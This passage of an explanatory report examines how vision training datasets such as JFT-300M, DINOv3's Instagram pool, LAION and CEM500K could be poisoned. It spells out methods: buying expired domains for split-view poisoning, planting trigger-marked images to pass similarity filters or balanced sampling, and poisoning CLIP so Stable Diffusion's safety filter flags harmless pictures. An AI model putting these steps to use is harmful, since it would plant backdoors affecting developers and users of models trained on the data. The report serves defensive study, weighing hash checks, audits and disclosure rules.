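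The benefit of more images now depends heavily on the test. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained equally long on datasets of different sizes. For the smallest model, going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples raised ImageNet accuracy only from 60.6% to 61.0%, but raised the score on a test of recognizing where photographs of everyday life came from from 24.2 to 27.9. Developers still have reason to collect more images, but much of the gain may come from subjects and places with few pictures, where planted images would make up a larger share.

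WebLI is the clearest link from these collections to recent open models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 models process images with a version of SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. SigLIP's developers trained the original version on WebLI. The Gemma team kept the encoder frozen while training the rest of the model, which would preserve any planted behavior in the encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), by contrast, reports much better results on tasks that combine images and text after further training of the newer Gemma 4 encoder. Such training might weaken a backdoor, but the developers did not test for that.

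Less is public about the images used to train closed models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude. Outsiders don't know whether any Google product still depends on JFT-300M, either directly or through an older model that helped filter newer data.

### Choosing images by their likeness to trusted ones

Meta's researchers have published more detail about how they select images. For the encoder DINOv2, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with a public repository of crawled web data, a description that fits Common Crawl. They extracted image URLs from its pages, dropped unsafe and restricted ones, and downloaded the rest. After removing duplicates and sexual content and blurring faces, they had 1.2 billion images.

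They then used smaller, trusted datasets such as ImageNet to decide which of these to keep. The software ran the pictures through an existing encoder and compared the outputs, using the same kind of similarity measure as SimCLR. For each picture in a large trusted dataset, it typically retrieved the four most similar web images, so a dataset of 14 million pictures could add up to 56 million others. For small trusted datasets, it grouped the web images into clusters and sampled from the clusters that matched. The final collection had 142 million images and took less than two days to select on 160 graphics processors.

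This method keeps out a lot of junk, but an attacker could design pictures to get through it. The trusted datasets are well known, so an attacker could take an ImageNet photograph, change the background a little, add a small trigger and post it online. The encoder would probably place the altered picture very close to the original, giving it a good chance of being among the original's four nearest neighbors. Oquab and colleagues removed near copies of pictures in the benchmarks' test and validation sets, but not of the training pictures that served as trusted examples. This attack is an inference from the method, and the crawler would still have to find the page.

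Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, also argue that DINOv2 is exposed to poisoning because it relies on unvetted web images. They propose a detector and test it on 176,200 images, using three kinds of attack. Their results don't indicate whether Meta's collection contains poison.

For DINOv3, Meta changed the source. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, write that they began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already gone through the platform's content moderation. They built the training data in three parts:

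- 1.689 billion images that software chose to give balanced coverage of different subjects
- images similar to those in trusted datasets, as in DINOv2
- existing public datasets, including ImageNet

The software sorted the pool into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 broad ones, then sampled from them so that subjects were more evenly represented than in the raw pool. A model trained on the mixture scored 87.0% on a test of identifying plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw pool.

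Balanced sampling could also favor an attacker. As a simplified example, suppose the software takes at most 68,000 images from each of the 25,000 broad clusters, which would give about the right total. The software would drop over 99% of a cluster of 10 million beach photographs, but if an attacker posted 50,000 unusual pictures that formed their own cluster, it would keep them all. The real procedure samples at several levels, so the effect could be smaller, and Siméoni and colleagues did not test it. An attacker would need only Instagram accounts, and content moderation is unlikely to remove a harmless-looking photograph because of a small mark.

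Images are still commonly selected for their similarity to trusted images. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a collection of 161 million images, and software retrieved about five sixths of them this way from a pool of two billion. The pool is private, as with DINOv3, although the method is public.

### Who could have poisoned JFT-300M

There appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning JFT-300M. This is weak evidence that the collection is clean, because outsiders can't check it. The risks below are inferences from how Google collected and stored the images.

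Outsiders can't edit the stored collection, but they could put pictures on the web before Google assembled it. Some public pictures certainly got in. Sun and colleagues found that JFT-300M contained near copies of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (11%) and of about 21% of the 8,000 images they used from another benchmark. These figures don't show how likely Google was to collect a new picture from an obscure site, because benchmark pictures often come from popular photo-sharing services and many people copy them.

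An outsider might also have influenced the labels. If the algorithm used the text around a picture or the links to its page, someone with many websites could have made a chosen label more likely. Fake clicks might have had a similar effect by distorting the user feedback. Google's papers don't describe the signals in enough detail to tell how hard this would have been, and the step that kept fewer than half of the candidate labels may have removed many of the false ones.

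An outside attacker also could not have checked whether a planted picture had got in, because the collection had no public index. The opportunity to plant one has largely passed, since Google had assembled the collection by July 2017. Newer collections are a more realistic target, and Chen and colleagues write that Google will refresh WebLI.

An attacker could repost an altered copy of JFT-300M only if the dataset were first leaked or stolen, but a fraudster could offer a complete fake. Some people might believe it was genuine, since *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers in Image Classification Tasks* (2023) wrongly states that Google made the collection public in 2019. Zhai and colleagues still described JFT as proprietary in 2021, as did Siméoni and colleagues in 2025. Anyone who downloaded the fake would have no published hashes to check it against.

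An insider with permission to change the stored files would have the most power to poison the dataset. They could see how many images each category had, pick one with fewer than 20 and add images to it. Read-only access, which is all a researcher needs to train a model, would not be enough. Google has not published who can change the collection or how it records changes.

Suppliers seem a smaller risk for JFT-300M, because Sun and colleagues credit teams at Google with building it and mention no outside vendor. The human raters who worked on JFT-3B might have been contractors. They could perhaps have let bad pictures through or removed good ones, but nothing suggests they could add new ones.

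### Secrecy against attackers and auditors

Keeping the collection private protects it from some attacks. Split-view poisoning would not work, because Google stores the images themselves and has never published a list of their addresses. Attackers also can't choose the most effective pictures to alter, because they can't see the collection.

Secrecy protects much less against someone who spreads poisoned pictures widely, hoping a crawler will collect some. It also prevents outside researchers from looking for such pictures or confirming that a suspicious one is in the collection. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) criticizes the fact that nobody outside Google really knows what JFT contains and that Google has never published a datasheet, a standard description of a dataset's origin and contents.

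Google did publish a datasheet for WebLI, but it would be of little use for finding poison. It gives the collection period, the size and a general account of the filters, without listing the sources. Chen and colleagues also analyzed a random sample of 112,782 examples for the apparent age and gender of the people shown. If someone had planted 10,000 images among WebLI's 9.6 billion, the expected number in a sample of that size would be

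$$10{,}000 \times \frac{112{,}782}{9.62 \times 10^9} \approx 0.12$$

so there would be only about an 11% chance of drawing even one. Finding a small attack requires searching the whole collection for suspicious patterns, which only the owner can do unless it gives someone else access.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Companies must give the approximate amount of each kind of data, name the large public datasets they used and describe private ones in general terms. If they scraped content themselves, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must also state whether they used customers' data or synthetic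 data, and explain how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

The template doesn't require developers to list individual images, publish hashes or give auditors access. A summary could reveal that a developer took many pictures from a site where anyone can upload, which would help outsiders judge the risk, but it wouldn't reveal whether any of those pictures were poisoned. The list of domains would give attackers limited help, since the domains of the largest sites rarely expire. The requirement also doesn't cover research models that a company never offers in the EU. PaLI was a research prototype that Google did not release, so a company could train a similar model on a private collection without publishing a summary.

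An independent auditor with confidential access could search for poison without giving attackers a list of targets. Google could also publish a single hash of the whole collection. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the images, but an auditor could later use it to check that nobody had changed the collection since then.

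## LAION and other image datasets published as lists of links

LAION, a nonprofit research organization, publishes image datasets that are larger than JFT-300M and open to everyone. The largest, LAION-5B, lists 5.85 billion images with captions. LAION distributes the images' web addresses rather than the images themselves, so users have to download each image from the site that hosts it. If a site has changed hands since LAION listed it, the new owner can choose which image users get.

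### How LAION built its lists

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl's metadata files by extracting the address of every image that had alt-text. Roughly 300 cloud machines downloaded the images. Software then dropped any image-text pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

The main filter was OpenAI's CLIP. Its image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ produce lists of numbers of the same length, so software can score how well a picture $x$ matches a caption $c$:

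$$s(x, c) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert \, \lVert g(c)\rVert}$$

The team kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This cut about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. For the smaller LAION-400M, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose a cutoff of 0.3 by looking at examples.

The score measures only how well a caption matches its picture. The hobbyist's photograph of bicycle gears would probably pass with the caption "rear derailleur" and fail with "cheap flights," regardless of who posted it or why.

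*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes a similar dataset, DataComp. Its curators also collect image addresses with alt-text and filter the pairs with CLIP, but they first discard material that classifiers flag as toxic or sexual. Gupta and Passerone put DataComp's pool at 12.8 billion pairs before filtering.

Models trained on these open lists perform nearly as well as those trained on private data. One of OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on private data, reached 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. The same design reached 72.8% when trained on LAION-400M and 75.2% when trained on the English part of LAION-5B. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of LAION-5B, although LAION advised using the dataset only for research.

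### Why LAION publishes addresses

LAION leaves out the images for practical and legal reasons. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the images in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes. LAION also doesn't own the copyright in the images and claims rights only over its metadata. In a statement about the dataset's contents, LAION (2023) stressed that it offers only links to material on the public web.

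Links also give people some control over their own pictures. Someone who finds a private photograph of themselves in LAION-5B can ask the host site to delete it, and if the site does, later downloaders won't get it. But whoever controls the address controls what downloaders receive, so anyone who takes over the address can replace the photograph.

Publishing a dataset as a list of links makes split-view poisoning possible. Because the list is public, an attacker can search it for expired domains that once hosted many of the images and buy them, instead of guessing which pages a crawler will visit. People who download the dataset then get the attacker's pictures with the original captions, and those pictures never pass through LAION's filter. Hacking a site that is still in use would also work, but buying an expired domain is legal and takes little skill.

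LAION's documentation doesn't guarantee that the linked images will stay online. It also states that LAION did not save the raw data, so there is no official copy to compare a suspicious download with.

### What expired domains cost in 2022 and 2023

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could have bought. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centers, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of the expired domains were for sale, leaving out any held by resellers. The table covers eight of the datasets, and its last two columns are minimums.

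| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for 1,000 dollars | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | Not given |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
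| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

A sensible attacker would start with the domains that host the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost at most 60 dollars a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, or nearly 700 per dollar.

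Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to build, and some of the first domains its curators visited had expired before they published the list. On the day of its release, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To estimate how many people did so, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for a year from August 2022. The domains returned an error message instead of an image, so the experiment did not poison anyone's data.

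To separate dataset downloads from ordinary web traffic, the team set two conditions. A visitor's IP address had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each domain. Those images also had to make up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this standard, the team counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (The paper gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another.)

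The true number of downloads was probably higher, because the method misses people who split the work between several IP addresses or download only part of a dataset, as many users of LAION-5B do. But a download doesn't necessarily lead to a trained model, and some of the 800 downloads were of small, old collections of celebrity faces.

### A search for real attacks

The team also looked for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. They had the original CC3M images and compared their appearance with that of current downloads. Only one domain had changed in this way, and it belonged to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement.

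The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. The team used the CLIP outputs that LAION had published for the original images and found that about 175 million images had changed at least slightly within five months of release. They checked a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains that hosted a changed image, including the 700 that hosted the most, and found nothing malicious.

A large attack on LAION-400M would probably have shown up among those 700 domains, but an attacker who changed only a few hundred images could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also ended in August 2022, before the paper made the method and its price public.

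### Three pictures in three million

Owning 41,000 images in a dataset helps an attacker only if that many can change a model. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) had already shown that far fewer can be enough if the attacker also controls the captions.

They attacked models built like CLIP, which use contrastive learning with each picture and its own caption as the matching pair. The finished model can then classify pictures without any labeled examples. The user writes a description $t_i$ of each category, such as "a photo of a dog," and the model picks the closest one:

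$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_i \; f(x) \cdot g(t_i)$$

The simplest attack targets a single picture $x'$. To make the model call it a basketball, the attacker collects captions that mention basketballs and adds $x'$ to the training data with each of them:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \text{ is a caption about basketballs}\}$$

The attacker needs to vary the captions because training can fit a false pair either by moving the picture's embedding toward the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding toward the picture's. When the same picture comes with many different captions, moving its embedding is easier than moving all the captions' embeddings.

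Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on CC3M with poisoned image-caption pairs added. With three poisoned pairs among three million, models choosing from 1,000 categories put the target picture in the wrong one 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pictures, 15 poisoned pairs worked 20% of the time.

A backdoor needs more poisoned examples, because it has to work on any picture that carries the trigger. The team stamped a checkerboard covering less than 1% of the image on many different pictures and gave them captions from the target category. With 300 of these (0.01% of the data), the backdoor worked about half the time. The encoder's outputs for two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both pictures carried the checkerboard.

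The number of poisoned pictures mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues later found for poisoned items in language models' training data. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset size was 50,000 or three million. With only 75, it weakened once the dataset grew past a million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters but worked consistently at 30 million, which is still small by current standards.

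*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) emphasizes that such attacks change the encoder's output as well as the final labels. A classifier later built on the encoder may therefore inherit the backdoor, but this doesn't always happen. Carlini and Terzis found that the model could misclassify pictures when it compared them with written descriptions, while a classifier trained on the same encoder was unaffected. They left the reason to future research.

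### Controlling the picture but not the caption

Carlini and Terzis assume that an attacker can choose both the picture and its alt-text, and anyone who puts up a new web page can do so. But to get into LAION, the pair would have to pass the CLIP filter, and the captions in their poisoned pairs deliberately don't match the images. A photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball would probably score too low. Carlini and Terzis did not test their attack against such a filter.

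An attacker who buys an expired domain doesn't have to get images past the filter. The attacker can't change the captions on LAION's list, but can first search it for suitable captions and then buy the domains in the matching links.

Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. In one version, they chose ten ImageNet categories, such as "apple." For each category, they found 1,000 images that had captions mentioning it and were hosted on domains for sale, and replaced all 1,000 with a single unrelated picture. Buying the domains for all ten categories would have cost at most $1,000.

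In the other version, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The filter compares a picture's CLIP output with a list of forbidden concepts, so a poisoned CLIP encoder can make it misclassify pictures. The team picked ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images that LAION's list marked as unsafe. LAION published those marks to help users remove such material, but an attacker can also use them to choose captions.

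The team trained one model on the dataset with all 20 attacks in it. The wrong category won for 60% of the target pictures in the first version, and the safety filter flagged about 90% of the harmless ones in the second. Each attack used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. (An appendix to the paper gives a figure ten times too small.)

There were only ten targets of each kind, so 60% means six pictures and 90% means nine. These results come from one training run, and a repeat could give noticeably different rates. The team also did not try fewer than 1,000 replacements, so the experiment doesn't establish how many an attacker needs.

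The attack is also narrower than a backdoor. It changed how the model handled one particular picture that the model was trained on repeatedly. That could be enough to get a company's logo or a well-known news photograph blocked, but the experiment didn't test whether the attack would affect other pictures of the same subject.

Downloaders could probably have caught many of these replacements by running the CLIP filter again. LAION's list includes each pair's original matching score, and an unrelated picture with a caption about apples should score much lower. Carlini and colleagues don't report trying this. The CLIP model that LAION used is public, so a skilled attacker might get around the filter by making small changes to the picture until it scored high.

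### What a hash check costs

The standard defense against split-view poisoning is for the curator to publish a hash of each picture next to its address. An attacker can't produce a different picture with the same hash, so checking the hash of each downloaded picture stops the attack, provided the published hash came from the original. Because LAION didn't keep its raw data, any hashes it computed after release would confirm only that a picture hadn't changed since it was hashed.

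Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes. Websites often resize their pictures or save them in a newer format, which changes the hash even though the pictures look the same. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on CC3M, using a 2018 copy as the reference. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

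Curators could use a perceptual hash instead, which changes little when a picture is resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes one for each image. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original, so comparing these hashes catches accidental changes better than deliberate ones.

As a compromise, a curator might discard an altered picture only if its domain has also changed owners, as text curators could do with Common Crawl pages. This would keep many harmless pictures that a strict check would discard. It would not stop someone who hacked a site, and checking the ownership of millions of domains would take a lot of work.

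Reviewers of Carlini and colleagues' paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in established security methods. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Both points are fair. Integrity checks are old and well understood, but people who build models have a reason not to use them, because the checks reduce the amount of training data.

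### Which datasets and tools check

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of several datasets added hashes of the image files. The 2024 revision of their paper lists CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B. An earlier release of LAION-5B included hashes only of each address and caption, which can't show whether the image itself has changed.

A published hash helps only if the download software checks it. About three quarters of the requests to the team's domains appeared to come from img2dataset, a free program that LAION's developers wrote for downloading large lists of images. The team added optional hash checking to it, but experience with two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, suggests that many users will download without it. Both datasets already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for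 each could check them.

New datasets also kept appearing without hashes. Carlini and colleagues list MMC4-FF, OBELISC and the image links in RefinedWeb, all released in 2023, after the first version of their paper.

In guidance issued in May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British and New Zealand partners recommended the strict version of the hash check, which would mean losing most of the pictures in a dataset like CC3M. Their advice to protect data from the moment an organization takes it in is easier to follow. A company that downloads pictures from a list of links could hash each one as it arrives and train only on the stored copies. This would guard against later tampering and give investigators a fixed record to search, but it would not remove any poison already in the original download.

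### What LAION's 2024 re-release changed

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline and re-released it eight months later as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION checked its links against lists of addresses and image hashes from child protection organizations (LAION, 2024). As a result, it removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that the Stanford researchers had found, according to a statement that 404 Media quotes.

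These hashes identify known illegal pictures so that LAION can remove them. Protecting against split-view poisoning requires hashes that confirm a picture is still the one LAION listed. Re-LAION-5B seems to have those as well, since heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each entry as an address with a hash of the image file. A user who doesn't check downloaded pictures against those hashes is as exposed to expired domains as before the list was cleaned.

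The episode also suggests how hard it is to find a small amount of bad material in an open dataset. The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million. They had been public for more than a year and a half before the Stanford report, and LAION's filters for illegal content had missed them. Child protection organizations keep lists of known abuse images, but there is no similar list of poisoned images, and a harmless-looking photograph with the wrong caption would be much harder to recognize.

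Removing a link from the official list doesn't remove the picture from copies that people have already downloaded. The Decoder notes that people who hold these copies can compare the old and new lists and delete the pictures whose links were removed, but LAION can't make them do it. Models that have trained on the pictures are even harder to correct. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw models that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News. Runway ML, which had been hosting an older version of Stable Diffusion, took it down the same week that LAION released the cleaned list.

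## CEM500K: a small scientific dataset of cell images

CEM500K is a public collection of about half a million electron microscope images of cells. Ryan Conrad and Kedar Narayan built it from their own laboratory's images and other scientists' public data. Users download the image files rather than a list of links, so nobody can change the images by buying an expired domain, as they can with LAION. But more than half of the three-dimensional scans used to make CEM500K came from outside the laboratory. The collection is also small enough that a single source can supply a noticeable share of it.

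### Why biologists wanted unlabeled images

An electron microscope forms an image with electrons instead of light and can show details a few nanometers across, such as the membranes of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Many laboratories image a block of tissue layer by layer and stack the pictures into a three-dimensional volume. Before biologists can measure anything in the volume, someone has to mark which pixels belong to which structure. This is called segmentation, and it can take months or years by hand.

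Software can do some of this work, but a model trained on one experiment often fails on the next, as Conrad and Narayan (2021) explain in *CEM500K, a large-scale heterogeneous unlabeled cellular electron microscopy image dataset*. Most labeled datasets cover a single experiment or kind of tissue. Labeling more images is slow because it takes experts, and volunteers can recognize only some of the structures. The labels also don't transfer well between tasks. Thousands of hours spent tracing nerve fibers would probably do little to help a model find mitochondria.

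Conrad and Narayan pretrained a model on varied, unlabeled images so that a laboratory could adapt it to its own tissue with a few labeled examples.

### From 5.3 million patches to half a million

Conrad and Narayan built CEM500K from 591 volumes and 9,626 flat images from 101 unrelated projects. Their own laboratory supplied 251 of the volumes. There was no central place to find such data, so the team searched for the other 340 by hand in public archives, GitHub repositories and publications. Some of the data they found was in video files.

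Software sliced the volumes into flat images and cut these into patches of 224 by 224 pixels. If a volume had about the same resolution in every direction, the software sliced it along all three axes. At the most common pixel spacing, 15 to 20 nanometers, a patch covers 3 to 4.5 micrometers, only part of a typical animal cell.

| Step | Patches left | What the step mainly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing and cropping | 5.3 million | |
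| Removal of near-duplicates | 1.1 million | Neighboring slices that look almost the same, and patches of empty resin |
| Filtering by a classifier | 0.5 million | Patches that are mostly blank, have low contrast or show something other than cells |

To find near-duplicates, the software computed a difference hash for each patch. This is a kind of perceptual hash, 64 bits long, that records where a shrunken copy of the picture gets brighter or darker from one point to the next. The distance between two patches $a$ and $b$ is the number of bits in which their hashes differ:

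$$d(a,b) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \left| h_k(a) - h_k(b) \right|$$

The software treated patches with distances below 12 as near-duplicates and kept one from each group at random. It compared patches only within the same source dataset. Checking all 5.3 million against each other would have required about 14 trillion comparisons.

For the last step, Conrad and Narayan sorted 14,000 patches by hand into informative and uninformative ones. A patch counted as uninformative if uniform material, such as resin or the inside of a nucleus, filled at least 80% of it. They chose this cutoff because their pretraining method can crop a view as small as a fifth of the patch. If cellular detail filled less than a fifth, many crops would show nothing useful. They trained a classifier on 12,000 of the sorted patches and tested it on the other 2,000. Given one patch of each kind, it would rate the informative one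 higher about 96% of the time.

The finished set has 496,544 patches and takes up 25 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the raw set.

### What curation gained

To test the effect of each step, Conrad and Narayan used a contrastive method called MoCoV2 to pretrain the same encoder on the patches that remained after that step. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on top of it to segment images from seven benchmarks. They scored the results by the Jaccard similarity between the pixels the model marked and the correct ones, which is 1 for a perfect match.

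UroCell, a set of images of the urinary tract lining, showed the largest gain. The table also gives the average for three benchmarks of mouse brain tissue.

| Pretraining data | Patches | UroCell | Mouse brain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.208 | 0.730 |
| One large volume of mouse brain | 1 million | 0.638 | 0.893 |
| Raw patches | 5.3 million | 0.652 | 0.883 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 1.1 million | 0.699 | 0.890 |
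| CEM500K | 0.5 million | 0.729 | 0.893 |

On UroCell, removing nine tenths of the patches improved the score by 0.077. Part of this gain may come from training time. Every model trained for 450,000 steps, which is 120 passes through CEM500K but only about 11 through the raw patches. A longer run on the raw set might have closed some of the gap, and Conrad and Narayan give faster learning as one likely reason for the gain.

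The comparison with the single mouse brain suggests that variety matters more than quantity. A million patches from that one volume worked as well as CEM500K on other mouse brains but much worse on the urinary tract. Conrad and Narayan write that the collection still leans heavily toward mice and brains and needs more images of uncommon organisms and tissues, and they invite other researchers to contribute. An attacker could therefore offer images of an unusual tissue, which is what the curators most want.

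### How laboratories have used it

Many users never handle the images. The CEM500K entry in the archive also contains a pretrained encoder, which laboratories can download instead. Conrad and Narayan trained it for four days on four graphics processors. *Cell Structure Segmentation in TEM Images of Murine Skin Melanoma Cells*, for instance, compares several networks, including two that start from CEM500K encoders. *DeepEM Playground*, a set of tools for microscopy laboratories, uses an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs for one of its examples, because that example combines several network designs and the CEM500K encoder comes in only one.

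Xing, Xie and Bader (2025), in *RETINA*, used the CEM500K images to pretrain a newer model. The software blurs each patch, adds noise, changes the brightness and crops pieces, and the model learns by trying to reconstruct the original. After fine-tuning, RETINA beat the older CEM500K model on all five benchmarks, although the margin ranged from 0.084 on human platelets to 0.001 on a volume of brain cortex. On the platelets, RETINA scored 0.552 and a similar network without pretraining scored 0.266, so the gain was not just due to the newer design.

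A larger version followed in 2022. According to the archive record, Narayan (2022), in *CEM1.5M*, it has 1,592,753 images from 651 sources, and Narayan curated it in largely the same way. It led to a chain of further work:

- Narayan (2022) describes a labeled subset of 21,860 images, in which people have marked 135,285 individual mitochondria.
- *Instance segmentation of mitochondria in electron microscopy images* (2023) used the two collections to train MitoNet, a model that finds mitochondria.
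- *Segment Anything for Microscopy* used the labeled images to help train a more general model.
- *CLEM-Reg*, a program that lines up light and electron microscope images of the same cells, runs MitoNet as one of its steps.

A planted patch could affect this later work by changing a pretrained encoder or by being among the images people labeled. The second route is limited, because only about 1.4% of CEM1.5M was labeled, and someone looked at each of those images closely enough to outline the mitochondria.

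CEM500K is no longer large for its field. *Unifying the Electron Microscopy Multiverse through a Large-scale Foundation Model* describes a collection of 5 million electron microscope images, and *EMCFsys* describes one of 4 million. Some researchers are also trying encoders that were not built for microscopy. In *Are FMs FMing?*, Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann used images of mouse and fly nerve tissue to test DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of CLIP trained on LAION. A biology laboratory that uses one of these encoders takes on whatever risks come with training on photographs from Instagram or the open web.

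### Planting a volume in the sources

CEM500K was finished in December 2020, so an attacker can no longer plant images in it, but could still target a successor assembled in the same way. The attack described here is an inference from the published pipeline, and Conrad and Narayan did not test anything like it.

The attacker can get realistic microscopy images without a microscope, because much of the public data has no restrictions on reuse. They could download an existing volume, add a small mark throughout it, and publish the result on GitHub as a new dataset with a believable description. GitHub doesn't review scientific data. The main obstacle is the curators, who look for datasets by hand and might recognize the tissue or pass over data with no accompanying publication.

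Slicing and cropping would distort or remove a carelessly placed mark. A mark at the same spot on every layer forms a column through the block, so a slice taken from the side shows a stripe instead of the mark. To appear in every patch, the mark has to repeat at least every 224 pixels. The curation code is public, so an attacker could run it and adjust the mark.

Removing near-duplicates would delete some of the poisoned patches, but at about the same rate as clean ones, because a small mark changes few of the 64 bits in a patch's hash. The software never compares patches from different sources, so it also wouldn't detect that the whole volume was a copy of one already in the collection.

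The classifier might reject a patch with an obviously artificial mark, since the people who sorted its training examples labeled non-cellular objects as uninformative. But they kept patches with flaws from sample preparation or imaging, so a mark that looked like a speck of dirt or stain could pass. A mark covering 1% of the patch, a square about 22 pixels on a side, would leave nearly all of the useful detail in place. The project's web page, volume-em's *The CEM Dataset*, offers the trained classifier for download, so an attacker could check every patch before publishing it.

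The hand-sorting gave people a small chance of noticing something. If 500 of the 1.1 million patches had carried a mark, the expected number among the 14,000 that people looked at would have been

$$500 \times \frac{14{,}000}{1{,}100{,}000} \approx 6$$

This is far better than the WebLI sample, which would be expected to contain only 0.12 planted images if 10,000 were planted in the full dataset. But the people sorting patches were looking for blank or blurry ones, and six specks of dirt would not have stood out.

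Activating a backdoor would be even harder, because few outsiders can alter the micrographs that another laboratory analyzes. If the trigger resembled a common flaw, such as a speck of stain, it would sometimes appear without the attacker's help, and the model might then miss nearby mitochondria. The attacker couldn't control when this happened, and the laboratory might blame poor samples. Probably only someone who wanted to discredit a method or a rival's results would gain much from this.

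### Who checks the archive

CEM500K is stored in EMPIAR, the Electron Microscopy Public Image Archive, which the European Bioinformatics Institute runs in England. Conrad and Narayan also looked for source images in EMPIAR, among other places, so its checks matter for both the source images and the finished dataset.

Depositors need a personal account, and a senior scientist has to take responsibility for each entry. According to EMPIAR (2023), staff then check that the files and representative images match the description. Iudin, Korir and colleagues (2022), in *EMPIAR*, add that the curators also use automated tools. These checks would catch a volume of liver described as brain, but would probably miss a small mark, because staff look at a selection of the images and aren't searching for tampering. The archive is also growing fast, from 1,000 entries in September 2022 to 3,256 in November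 2026, according to EMPIAR.

Replacing files later is much harder than on a website. EMPIAR locks an entry when the depositor submits it, and on release copies the files to storage that is read-only for users. A depositor who wants to change a released entry has to justify the change to the staff, and EMPIAR keeps a public version history. Someone who stole a depositor's password would still have to persuade a curator to replace the files.

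The record for the dataset, Conrad and Narayan's *CEM500K* (2020), lists a release date of December 21, 2020, and a last modification on January 26, 2022, but not what changed. The change could have been anything from a corrected description to a different file.

EMPIAR can retire a bad entry to a separate public area or, in unusual cases, delete it. Neither step would remove the entry's images from datasets already built with them, such as CEM500K, which contains its own copies of the patches.

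### Checking a copy

To repost an altered copy, as in Wang and colleagues' scenario, an attacker would have to change only a few hundred patches, and EMPIAR's terms allow people to redistribute the data.

CEM500K's users have less reason to turn to an unofficial copy than users of a collection of several hundred terabytes, but the official download is somewhat inconvenient. Iudin and colleagues write that EMPIAR's ordinary browser download suits datasets of up to about 4 gigabytes, and the archive lists CEM500K at 16.61 gigabytes. (The images take up 25 gigabytes uncompressed, which probably explains the difference from the paper.) For larger datasets, users have to install one of two transfer programs, so someone in a hurry might prefer a site that offers the same files with one click.

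The surest way to avoid an altered copy is to download the dataset from EMPIAR or its official mirror in Osaka, Japan. A user who already has a copy from elsewhere can download the official one and compare file hashes. Comparing copies from both official sites would also reveal tampering at either one, unless the mirror had already copied the altered files.

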